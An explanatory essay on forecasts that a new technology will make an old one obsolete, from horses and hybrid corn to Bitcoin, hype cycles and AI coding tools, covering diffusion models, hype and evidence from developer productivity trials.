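# Predictions that a new technology will make the old one obsolete: cash, Bitcoin, 3D printing and AI programming

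## What it means to say a technology is obsolete

To predict that a technology will become obsolete is to predict that a newer one will take over its uses so fully that people abandon it. *How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns) describes how American bankers in the 1960s and 1970s came to expect a rapid and inevitable move to a "cashless society", in which electronic payments would replace notes and coins. In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter, told *The Times* of London that the world would end up with a single currency and that he believed it would be Bitcoin, a digital currency that no government issues (Shen 2018, *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Says Bitcoin Will Be the World's Universal Currency*). Enthusiasts for 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, have predicted that people will print what they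 need at home and that factories will lose their customers. Most recently, technology executives and researchers have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will write software well enough to put programmers out of work.

The prediction that AI will make programmers obsolete rests mostly on coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run, test and change software over many steps with little human input. A person gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug that customers have reported, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs it and uses any errors to decide what to change next.

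### Five meanings of "replaced"

When people predict that a new technology will "replace" the incumbent, meaning the established technology or practice, they may mean at least five different things. The incumbent's share of use may fall, so that people do a smaller fraction of some task with it. Its absolute use may fall, so that people do the task with it less often than before, whatever its share. It may lose one function and keep others. The task itself may disappear because nobody needs to do it any more. Or an occupation may disappear because employers stop hiring people for the job built around the task.

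A technology can lose share while the number in use grows, as happened with the American horse in the 1850s. Railway companies more than tripled the country's track mileage that decade and took over much of the long-distance traffic, so the horse's share of that traffic must have fallen. But the number of horses, mules and donkeys rose by half over the decade, from 4.8 million in 1850, according to the government figures in Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. More trade meant that more wagons were needed to carry goods between farms, stations and shops.

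Absolute use of horses and mules fell much later, when farmers bought tractors. Csorba (1959), an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, reported in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that farms had almost 26 million of the animals in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, and called this an "almost complete replacement" by mechanical power. Yet about a third of American farms, most of them without a tractor, still used a horse or mule for work on at least one day in 1956. Workstock was most common in the South, where labour was cheap and a few acres of cotton or tobacco could not pay for a machine. Use also varied by job. Horses still pulled the machines on about 12 percent of the acreage planted with corn and cotton planters, compared with about 2 percent of the acreage planted with grain drills.

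Horses stopped being the main means of transport a century ago, but Americans still keep them for work and pleasure, as the farm-lending company Farmer Mac notes in *"Pasture" Prime?* (2025). Farmers went on ploughing with tractors, but most no longer had to harness and feed a plough team every day. Nobody now makes a living as a teamster driving horses through city streets, though farriers still earn one by shoeing them. A claim in 1956 that the tractor had replaced the horse would have been right about sowing grain but wrong about many small tobacco farms.

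### Claims that someone can check

A prediction that a technology will become obsolete can be tested only if its author says which function the new technology will take over, for whom, by what measure and by what date. Forecasters often leave out at least one of these. Dorsey predicted a single world currency and gave a rough date ("probably over ten years") but no measure. He could have meant that people would save in it, that shops would set prices in it, or that governments would collect taxes in it.

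In December 2024, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that business applications, the programs in which companies keep their accounts, orders and customer records, would probably "all collapse" in the era of AI agents. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) quotes the interview. Nadella argued that these programs are essentially databases with business rules on top. He expected the rules to move into the agents, which would update several databases at once, and companies would then begin to replace the underlying systems. But he gave no date, and "collapse" is ambiguous. A little later he spoke of Microsoft "trying to collapse it all", where the word seems to mean merging the pieces together. His prediction would therefore be right if companies stopped buying business applications, and perhaps also if they all bought a single larger one from Microsoft.

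A checkable version might run as follows:

> By 31 December 2029, AI agents will make more than half of all changes to customer records at US companies with over 1,000 employees, without going through a separate customer-management application.

The function is updating customer records, the users are large American companies, the measure is the agents' share of the changes, and the date is the end of 2029. Nadella might prefer other numbers, but with any numbers an auditor could check a sample of companies' logs in January 2030 to see whether the forecast had come true. Rewriting the forecast also requires choosing one meaning of "replaced". This version concerns share of use, so it could come true even if total sales of business applications kept growing and no clerk lost a job.

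### Diffusion and the S-curve

To choose a sensible date, a forecaster needs some idea of how a technology spreads through its possible users, a process researchers call diffusion. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Everett Rogers's 1962 book, which sorted adopters by how early they move: a few innovators, then early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and finally laggards. Later groups largely copy earlier ones, so the number of people who adopt each year rises while there are more and more users to copy, then falls when few people are left to adopt. A graph of the total over time looks like a stretched S, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

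Adoption of a technology may start to climb long after its invention. American farmers could buy tractors from about 1910, but few did before 1920, and the changeover from horses then took until about 1960. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reviews work by the economists Manuelli and Seshadri on the delay. The steepest fall in the quality-adjusted price of tractors came before 1920 and did not set off the change. Wages rose sharply between the mid-1930s and the end of the Second World War. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that this rise made a labour-saving machine worth buying, so a forecaster in 1920 would have needed to predict wages as well as understand tractors.

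Some inventions are never widely adopted. August Dvorak designed a keyboard layout in 1932 that Langrené and colleagues, following Rogers, consider much better to use than QWERTY, but typists stayed with QWERTY even when they moved from typewriters to computers.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reduces each S-curve to three numbers: the date it begins, its slope, and its ceiling, the level at which it flattens out. The paper applies them to hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant on a large scale in the 1930s. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. The ceilings differed as well, so the old seed was obsolete in Iowa but still widely used a few hundred miles further west. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, and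 the South was heading for 70 to 80 percent, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had already levelled off at 30 to 60 percent.

Some technologies do reach 100 percent adoption. In Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve major industrial innovations, which Stokey also reviews, all the firms eventually adopted each one, though the time until half the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years.

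### The Fisher-Pry formula

Where a new technology and an old one serve the same need, the standard description of the contest is the one that Fisher and Pry (1971) proposed in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. Let f be the new technology's share of use, so that the incumbent's share is 1 − f. Then

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀)),

where t is the date, t₀ is the date at which each technology has half the market, and k sets the speed. The formula follows from a simple assumption about growth, df/dt = k·f·(1 − f): the newcomer gains share in proportion both to the share it already has and to the share still left to win. Frank Bass's well-known 1969 equation for the sales of new products adds a term for people who adopt without waiting for anyone else, and if that term is zero it reduces to the same thing.

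The ratio on the left is useful because it grows by the same factor every year, so on a logarithmic scale it traces a straight line from the first sales to the last. On the same scale, the line for the share alone bends as the market fills up, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out for sources of electric power.

Fisher and Pry measured speed by the "takeover time", the time a new technology takes to go from a 10 percent share to 90 percent. The ratio rises 81-fold in that time, from 1/9 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the takeover time is 4.4/k. Peterka and Fleck (1978) reprint the seventeen cases in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and 8.75 years for detergent replacing soap in the United States. Detergent's k was therefore about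 0.5, and it reached the halfway point in 1951. For 1949 the formula gives a ratio of exp(−1), or 0.37, and so a detergent share of 27 percent. It gives 73 percent for 1953 and 88 percent for 1955.

Most of the cases on the list lay close to the line, except rubber, where governments had pushed the synthetic product during the Second World War. One entry, plastics replacing metal in cars, was still largely a forecast. The list gives it a takeover time of 16 years and puts the halfway point at 1981, ten years after Fisher and Pry published, but cars still consist mostly of metal.

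The formula describes only shares, as Peterka and Fleck stress. A technology's share can fall while its use rises, so a falling share does not by itself show that the technology is becoming obsolete. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) forecasts that coal and oil together will fall from 63 percent of the world's energy in 2018 to 56 percent in 2050, while the amount people burn will grow from about 8,400 to about 9,400 million tons of oil equivalent.

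The other, more serious feature of the formula is that it assumes complete replacement. *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, lists among the formula's assumptions that new technologies often completely supplant older ones. With f and 1 − f as the only two shares, f must eventually approach 100 percent. Fitting the formula to a few years of sales can therefore give a date for the old technology's disappearance, but it is not evidence that the technology will disappear.

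Fisher and Pry warned that some substitutions might stop short because parts of a market were "locked". Some later users of their method were less careful. From 1977 Cesare Marchetti applied it to the world's energy sources, and his lines fitted more than a century of data. Modis writes that the shares of coal and natural gas had begun to deviate from those lines in the mid-1960s. Defenders of the method expected the deviations to disappear, but they grew.

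### The same start and a different ceiling

The repair is to let the ceiling be some number C, which may be less than 100 percent:

f/(C − f) = exp(k(t − t₀)),

with t₀ now the date at which the newcomer reaches half its ceiling. This is the form that Griliches fitted to corn. Suppose that two technologies each begin with 1 percent of their market and share the speed of American detergent, k = 0.5, but that one can eventually take the whole market and the other only a fifth of it. The starting ratios are 1/99 and 1/19. The halfway dates follow from their logarithms: 9.2 years for the technology that can take everything and 5.9 years for the one that cannot.

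| Year | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 19.8% |

After two years, the gap between the two incumbents is a fifth of a percentage point, which few market surveys could detect. After fifteen years, one has almost disappeared, while the other still has four-fifths of its market.

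More precise surveys would be of limited help. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a family of S-curves that grow at exactly the same rate until they reach half their ceilings, so nobody could tell them apart before that point, even with perfect data. Real markets may well behave like this, since the early figures come from innovators and early adopters. If the majority has different needs, the early data don't yet show how it will behave.

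The errors from curve-fitting don't cancel out either. Fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field that recommends favouring the highest ceiling among the candidates. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a July 2020 paper that used an S-curve to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. So forecasters tend to expect too much of a new technology if they assume a complete takeover, and too little if they let a program find the ceiling in early data.

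Estimating the ceiling on adoption requires knowledge of the users. Griliches attributed the low ceilings in western Kansas and Nebraska to poor and erratic yields, which meant that hybrid seed repaid its cost only on the better or irrigated fields. He added that a ceiling is not constant and would rise if breeders produced better hybrids.

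## What counts as hype

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when they were made. It does not matter whether a claim later came true or whether the speaker believed it. When a technology is new, nobody knows for certain how much it will be able to do, and the people who sell it have a reason to predict a lot.

Some scholars use the word more widely. In *How media hype affects our physics teaching*, Meyer, Passante and colleagues (2023) count as hype any optimistic coverage "designed to drum up excitement", ranging from well-founded prediction through speculation to absurdity. Their examples concern quantum computers, which use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations. They consider it well founded to say that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, will break RSA, a common form of encryption, but speculative to say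 that quantum computing will revolutionise drug development. On the narrower definition, the statement about RSA is hype only if the speaker adds a date, because the mathematics supports the algorithm but does not show when engineers will build a large enough machine.

### Error, optimism, fraud and self-fulfilling promises

Suppose a start-up's new battery has survived 200 charges in the laboratory, and a car needs one that survives 1,000. If the chief executive reports 400 because a faulty instrument counted every charge twice, she has made an honest error. If she says she hopes to reach 1,000 and puts the odds at one in three, she is an optimist, and her listeners know how far the evidence goes. If she announces that her batteries will power most new cars within five years, that is hype, even if she believes it. If she tells investors that the battery has already survived 1,000 charges,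 knowing that it hasn't, she is committing fraud.

A prediction is harder to judge when believing it can help make it true. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, quote Toby Lenk, the chief executive of the online toy shop eToys, in February 2000: "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand." Lenk believed that traditional shops would soon disappear. Investors then valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. If enough investors had kept believing him, eToys could have kept raising money until it was large enough to make a profit. Spreading the belief was therefore part of the plan, much as it was for the bankers who prepared together for a cashless society. For such predictions, the evidence has to show that belief would be enough to make them true. Investors' confidence could pay for advertising, but it could not make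 toys cheaper to deliver, and eToys went bankrupt in 2001.

### Two hard cases

A forecast can fail without having been hype. RFID tags are small labels that a radio scanner can read, and their makers promised that companies would use them to track stock and cut losses. Then Wal-Mart, the world's largest retailer, demanded that its suppliers use them. That was good evidence that suppliers would soon be tagging their goods, since few could afford to lose Wal-Mart's business. But technical problems slowed adoption dramatically, according to *A model for picking technology winners?*, so a forecast based on Wal-Mart's demand would have been reasonable but wrong. The demand was not evidence that the tags would cut losses, so that wider promise needed separate support.

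A wild claim can also come true. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana wrote that software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, were "here to stay", and that information businesses that did not invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that the companies that did invest in the 1990s may have been the ones that harmed themselves. According to the research and consulting firm Gartner (2026), 17 percent of organisations have now deployed AI agents and more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Nwana was right that agents would last, but the warning to businesses was still hype, because today's agents run on large language models, which did not exist in 1996, and a company that bought agents then got none of the benefit.

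### The Gartner hype cycle

Gartner has published the best-known picture of hype since 1995. Its "hype cycle" is a curve that shows how expectations of a technology change over time, and Gartner divides it into five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press reports some successes, often along with scores of failures.
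3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Trials disappoint, interest fades and some producers go out of business. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Companies learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers bring out second and third versions.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off.

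RFID's peak came with Wal-Mart's demand, and its trough came with the technical problems that followed. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, first appeared on Gartner's cycle for emerging technologies in 2020. By August 2024 Gartner's analysts placed it past the peak and heading for the trough, as BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported. Gartner tells buyers of its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) that going through the whole cycle often takes three to five years and that "some fall off along the way".

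*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) explains the hype cycle as the sum of two curves. One is a bell-shaped wave of excitement that rises and then falls back to nothing. The other is an S-curve of the technology's maturity, which starts later and levels off at a plateau. Together they produce a peak, a dip and a recovery. The recovery comes entirely from the S-curve, so anyone who draws the full cycle for a new technology has already assumed that the technology will work. The Fisher-Pry formula has a similar flaw because it assumes that the new technology will completely replace the old one.

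Excitement can rise and collapse even if nobody exaggerates on purpose, because an invention's faults take time to come to light. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, imagine a pool of reports about an invention. New reports, all enthusiastic, arrive at a steady rate, and a fixed number of experts read the oldest ones first. If a report has waited less than a time T, the expert puts it back. If it has waited longer, the faults are known and the expert throws it away. While the pool is small, every report goes back, so the pool grows and the wait lengthens. If the experts read 20 reports a week and T is 50 weeks, the wait reaches T when the pool holds 1,000 reports, and soon afterwards the experts are throwing away one after another.

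### Do technologies follow the cycle?

Researchers who compared the cycle with data have mostly been critical. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to use a mathematical model to measure a technology's position. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports.

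A study of 151 technologies is weak evidence that most technologies pass through all five stages, although *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites it as showing this. The study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), took its technologies from Gartner's cycles of 2008 to 2017, and its abstract describes six ways of ranking them but no test of the curve. Gartner's charts could not test the curve on their own, since analysts decide where to place each technology on it.

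*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the investor Michael Mullany, reviews two decades of Gartner's charts. It concludes that many technologies die and that others progress unnoticed, according to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020). Smartphones are an example of the second kind. The writer David Gerard notes that they first appeared on the chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without having had a peak.

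*The Economist*'s August 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If the four in ten that recover are the same technologies as the fifth that complete the cycle, about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing and social media became widely used without a bust, while carbon nanotubes attracted excitement, lost it and have not recovered.

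These estimates are rough. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described the underlying data to the magazine as "vibe-based", and a technology may disappear from a chart because an analyst renamed it. Still, a company told that its new system is "in the trough" should not assume it will recover.

### Who gains from hype

Sellers gain most obviously from hype, because a customer who expects a technology to take over will buy sooner. Investors gain if they can sell their shares while others still believe in the technology. Consultants gain from confusion about what to buy. Gartner, for example, reserves its hype cycle research for paying clients. It also collects information from sellers, in more than 23,000 briefings by its own count, but says its findings are independent.

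Reporters get a better story from a revolution than from a modest improvement. Their stories also help universities. All six quantum computing lecturers Meyer and colleagues interviewed said that popular media drew students to their courses. Universities also forecast AI's effect on jobs while selling courses on AI, and Vinsel and Funk call this a possible conflict of interest in *Blinded by the Hype*.

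Some critics also spread hype. President Obama worried in public that AI would soon make many jobs obsolete, and Vinsel and Funk think the industry's claims had misled him. A warning that AI will soon abolish a million jobs relies on the same forecast as a sales pitch that it will soon save a million salaries. The warning gets the critic attention and gives the seller free advertising. Companies that attribute layoffs to AI may also prefer that explanation to a less flattering one.

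A person's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from somebody else. The owners of Toys "R" Us, for example, had an interest in calling eToys hype.

### Judging by sales

Vinsel, who studies technology and society, and Funk, a technology consultant, proposed in June 2022 that people ignore the news and look at market sizes and profits. They argued that even if productivity statistics miss some benefits, people buy things they find useful. In 2000 e-commerce brought in $446 billion in 2020 dollars, and internet software $282 billion. Two decades later, by their figures, AI brought in $17 billion, virtual reality $16 billion and blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, $1.9 billion. They included profits because investors can subsidise sales, as Uber's did while the company lost $29.5 billion.

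Sales figures are a good test of claims about the present. In June 2022, they were good evidence that anyone who said AI had already transformed the economy was exaggerating. They are a poor test of forecasts, because they measure how widely a technology has been adopted so far and are weak evidence of how widely it will eventually be adopted. American farmers had bought few tractors by 1920, so the same test would have dismissed tractors, which went on to replace horses. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Vinsel and Funk's article appeared, and within four years AI companies were selling many times $17 billion worth of products a year.

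### The defence of hype

Some economists and historians argue that inflated expectations are useful because they raise money that sober investors would not provide. *The Bubble Triangle*, a history of financial bubbles, gives three ways a bubble can help. It can lead more people to start companies. The technology those companies develop can lead to later inventions. The bubble can also fund projects that a fully efficient market would fund less. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill were among those who bought shares in a 19th-century British railway boom that ended in a crash, and the railway companies used the money to build lines across the country. Telecoms firms likewise laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s that later carried the internet.

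Shared expectations also help people coordinate. Few drivers will buy electric cars if there is nowhere to charge them, and few companies will build charging stations if nobody drives electric cars. If both groups expect electric cars to succeed, they can start buying and building.

But the people who lose money on hype are often not the people who benefit from it. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that a share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932. Radio succeeded, but people who bought at the top lost 97 percent of their money. Hype is not always necessary, either. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 88 technologies spanning 150 years and found that some produced bubbles and others did not. Bubbles depended partly on how uncertain the technology's future was, whether novice investors were paying attention, and whether people could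 buy shares in companies devoted to it. Vinsel and Funk note that Amazon and the habit of shopping online outlasted the dot-com crash, but they expected the boom of the early 2020s to leave much less. Even when hype does some good, it is still exaggeration.

### "Hype" as a way to dismiss a claim

People also call a claim hype to avoid examining it. After shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply in September 2024, the columnist Michael Hiltzik (2024) suggested in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* that the fall was evidence about the state of AI. But a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, which is different from what a technology can do. RCA's shares, for example, collapsed while radio was still spreading. In the same column, Hiltzik argued that developers had not stopped chatbots from making up answers, which is a better argument because anyone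 can check it by testing a chatbot.

Past hype is also weak evidence about a new technology. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that the inflated expectations of software agents in the 1990s prove nothing about agents today. Failed predictions are a reason for caution, and studies of forecast accuracy can help show how much caution is warranted, but someone still has to look at what the new systems do.

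Pessimists can go beyond their evidence too. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. Neural networks at the time had a single layer of adjustable connections. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen summarise the argument as a claim that such networks would never be useful for real-world tasks, and funding and interest fell away in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert had strong evidence about single-layer networks but very little about networks with many layers, which produced the breakthroughs of the 2010s.

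## Judging a technology from a first impression

Many predictions that one technology will replace another begin when somebody sees the new one work. First-impression extrapolation means inferring a technology's eventual reach from an early demonstration or a first use. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for a program that sorts invoices, gets one that works, and concludes that companies will soon stop employing programmers. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

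1. The chatbot wrote a working program.
2. A system that can write this program can do most of what programmers do.
3. AI will go on improving as fast as it has so far.
4. The work it still can't do is minor.
5. Therefore companies will stop employing programmers.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If the manager is 80 percent sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

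### What the audience doesn't see

A demonstration may work only because somebody prepared the conditions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the annual review of his own predictions by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, describes videos of human-shaped robots dancing and turning somersaults as "humanoid robot theater". The robots have practised each move for the exact floor and walls in the video. They can't yet cope with an unfamiliar room that has a towel on the floor, while children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house on their first visit.

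A new technology may also depend on people its users don't see. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Google's sister company Waymo runs driverless taxis. A Waymo car can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested help at once that the answers came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. On an ordinary day, a passenger would have had no reason to suspect that anyone was helping. A taxi that occasionally needs help still takes much less labour than a taxi with a driver, but an estimate of how many workers the service can replace has to count the helpers.

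### Performance and competence

Seeing a machine do one task and assuming it can do many others is a mistake that Brooks (2017) calls confusing performance with competence. People judge one another this way, and it usually works. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could answer neither question.

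Chatbots can now answer all of these questions, so the example no longer describes the best AI, but it still shows the error in the reasoning. The captions of 2017 were never evidence that the systems knew anything about babies. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake with language models. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising Brooks's 2025 review, explains that people would think a person who gave such fluent answers was very clever, so they assume the model is too.

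The early evidence on AI and programming came from a similarly narrow task. In the trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, were 56 percent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the server was very basic and unlike most software work, and that the AI had probably trained on a lot of similar code. The result is good evidence about small, self-contained programs but weak evidence about changing a million lines of code that other people wrote.

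### Progress that stops

When Brooks was raising money for his laboratory, he liked to show sponsors how much music storage a $400 iPod offered. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year until it reached 160 in 2007. Another ten years of doubling would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256 and the largest iPod had 128. Once a device could hold a person's whole music collection, customers stopped paying for more.

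Brooks says such a trend can end in three ways. Demand can run out, the trend can hit a physical limit, or it may never have been a steady process, which is how he sees progress in AI. He argues that the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was an isolated event thirty years in the making, and that no law determines when the next one will come.

Some trends continue for much longer than anyone could reasonably have expected. Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965 when he forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years. The number kept doubling for about fifty years, though more slowly. Brooks's iPod figures fitted their curve perfectly, but the ceiling depended on what users needed, as it did with hybrid corn.

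Exponential growth can also be too slow to matter. In 2001 a quantum computer factored 15, a number with four binary digits, or bits. By late 2024 the record was 35 bits, which is 31 doublings in the size of the number. At that pace, quantum computers would need more than 700 years to factor the smallest keys used in commercial RSA encryption, which have 1,024 bits. This estimate is also an extrapolation, and better error correction could overturn it.

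### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimists about AI of the "first step fallacy", the belief that early success shows the rest will follow. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, recalls the accusation in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He explains that anyone who calls something a first step is already assuming that there is a last one. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky, but that is no reason to think that more climbing will get them there.

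Sometimes the work left after a first demonstration is much larger than the work that led to it. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, as Brooks wrote in 2017, nobody had put driverless cars into ordinary service, because they also had to handle things like roadworks, pedestrians and broken traffic lights, which a spectator in 1987 might well have thought were details. He has since proposed, as a rule of thumb for robots, that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more for each additional nine. At 99.9 percent, a taxi company that gives 100,000 rides a week would still have 100 failures a week.

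Driverless taxis eventually arrived, so Dickmanns's van was a first step. It is a fallacy to treat a first step as a guarantee of success, but it is just as wrong to treat it as worthless.

Even if a new technology can do the whole job, people may not switch to it soon. Brooks reports seeing factories that kept computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they still worked. Most factories control their machines with small computers that began replacing electrical relays in 1968, and engineers still program them as though they were wiring relays together. One large manufacturer of these computers told him that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. Web software is less subject to such delays, because companies can install a new version within the hour at almost no cost. How quickly AI could displace programmers therefore depends partly on whether they work on websites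 or on factory controls.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

Despite these objections, a demonstration is useful evidence. It shows that the thing can be done, and it should raise a forecaster's confidence more when a technology with no future could not easily have done the same.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new robot has a 10 percent chance of eventually replacing the people who pack boxes in warehouses. Then its makers publish a video of it packing a box. Every robot that will replace packers could do this, but perhaps half of the robots that won't could do it too. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so the forecaster should raise the estimate to 18 percent. If the robot instead packs objects chosen by strangers, which every robot that will replace packers could do but only a tenth of the others could, the odds become 10:9, or 53 percent.

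Unseen tasks are therefore a much better test than rehearsed ones. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, certifies scores only on puzzles it keeps hidden, and an outside academic panel audits the process, according to its announcement of the scheme. Five AI companies sponsor its newest test, which makes the outside panel more important.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks counts a demonstration as solid only if it "works again and again", and he knows of no such demonstration of a robot helping an old person out of bed or onto a toilet. If a machine succeeds in all n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Ten perfect trials are thus compatible with a machine that fails one time in four. Showing that it works 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without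 a failure.

First impressions are also more reliable when the people trying the technology have nothing to gain from it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he still called the model impressive, but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. Enthusiasts' early tests could not answer that question, because enthusiasts choose what to try and which results to post. Even disinterested users can misjudge their own experience if no one measures it.

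### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known case is a trial that Becker and colleagues ran between February and June 2025 at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each job whether AI was allowed. When it was, the programmers could use any tool, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They were paid $150 an hour and finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

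Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The jobs actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had recorded the times themselves but had not noticed the slowdown. Outside economists had forecast a 39 percent saving, and outside machine-learning researchers had forecast 38 percent.

The trial was small, and METR put the true slowdown between 2 and 39 percent. Only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, but noted that many of these were specific to the setting and warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same projects. The more general finding is that experts who had months to form an opinion misjudged whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down.

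METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial, and AI now cut the time their tasks took by an estimated 18 percent, with a range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For the 47 newcomers the estimate was 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

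METR distrusts both numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back jobs that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the jobs for which the coin flip had ruled it out. This selection effect probably removed the jobs where AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely to be too low. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off others, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

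METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Some programmers reported enormous gains, but after the first trial, such reports are not enough to go on. Someone who had read the 2025 result as a verdict on AI coding tools in general would also have been judging them from a first impression.

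### A poor start taken as a ceiling

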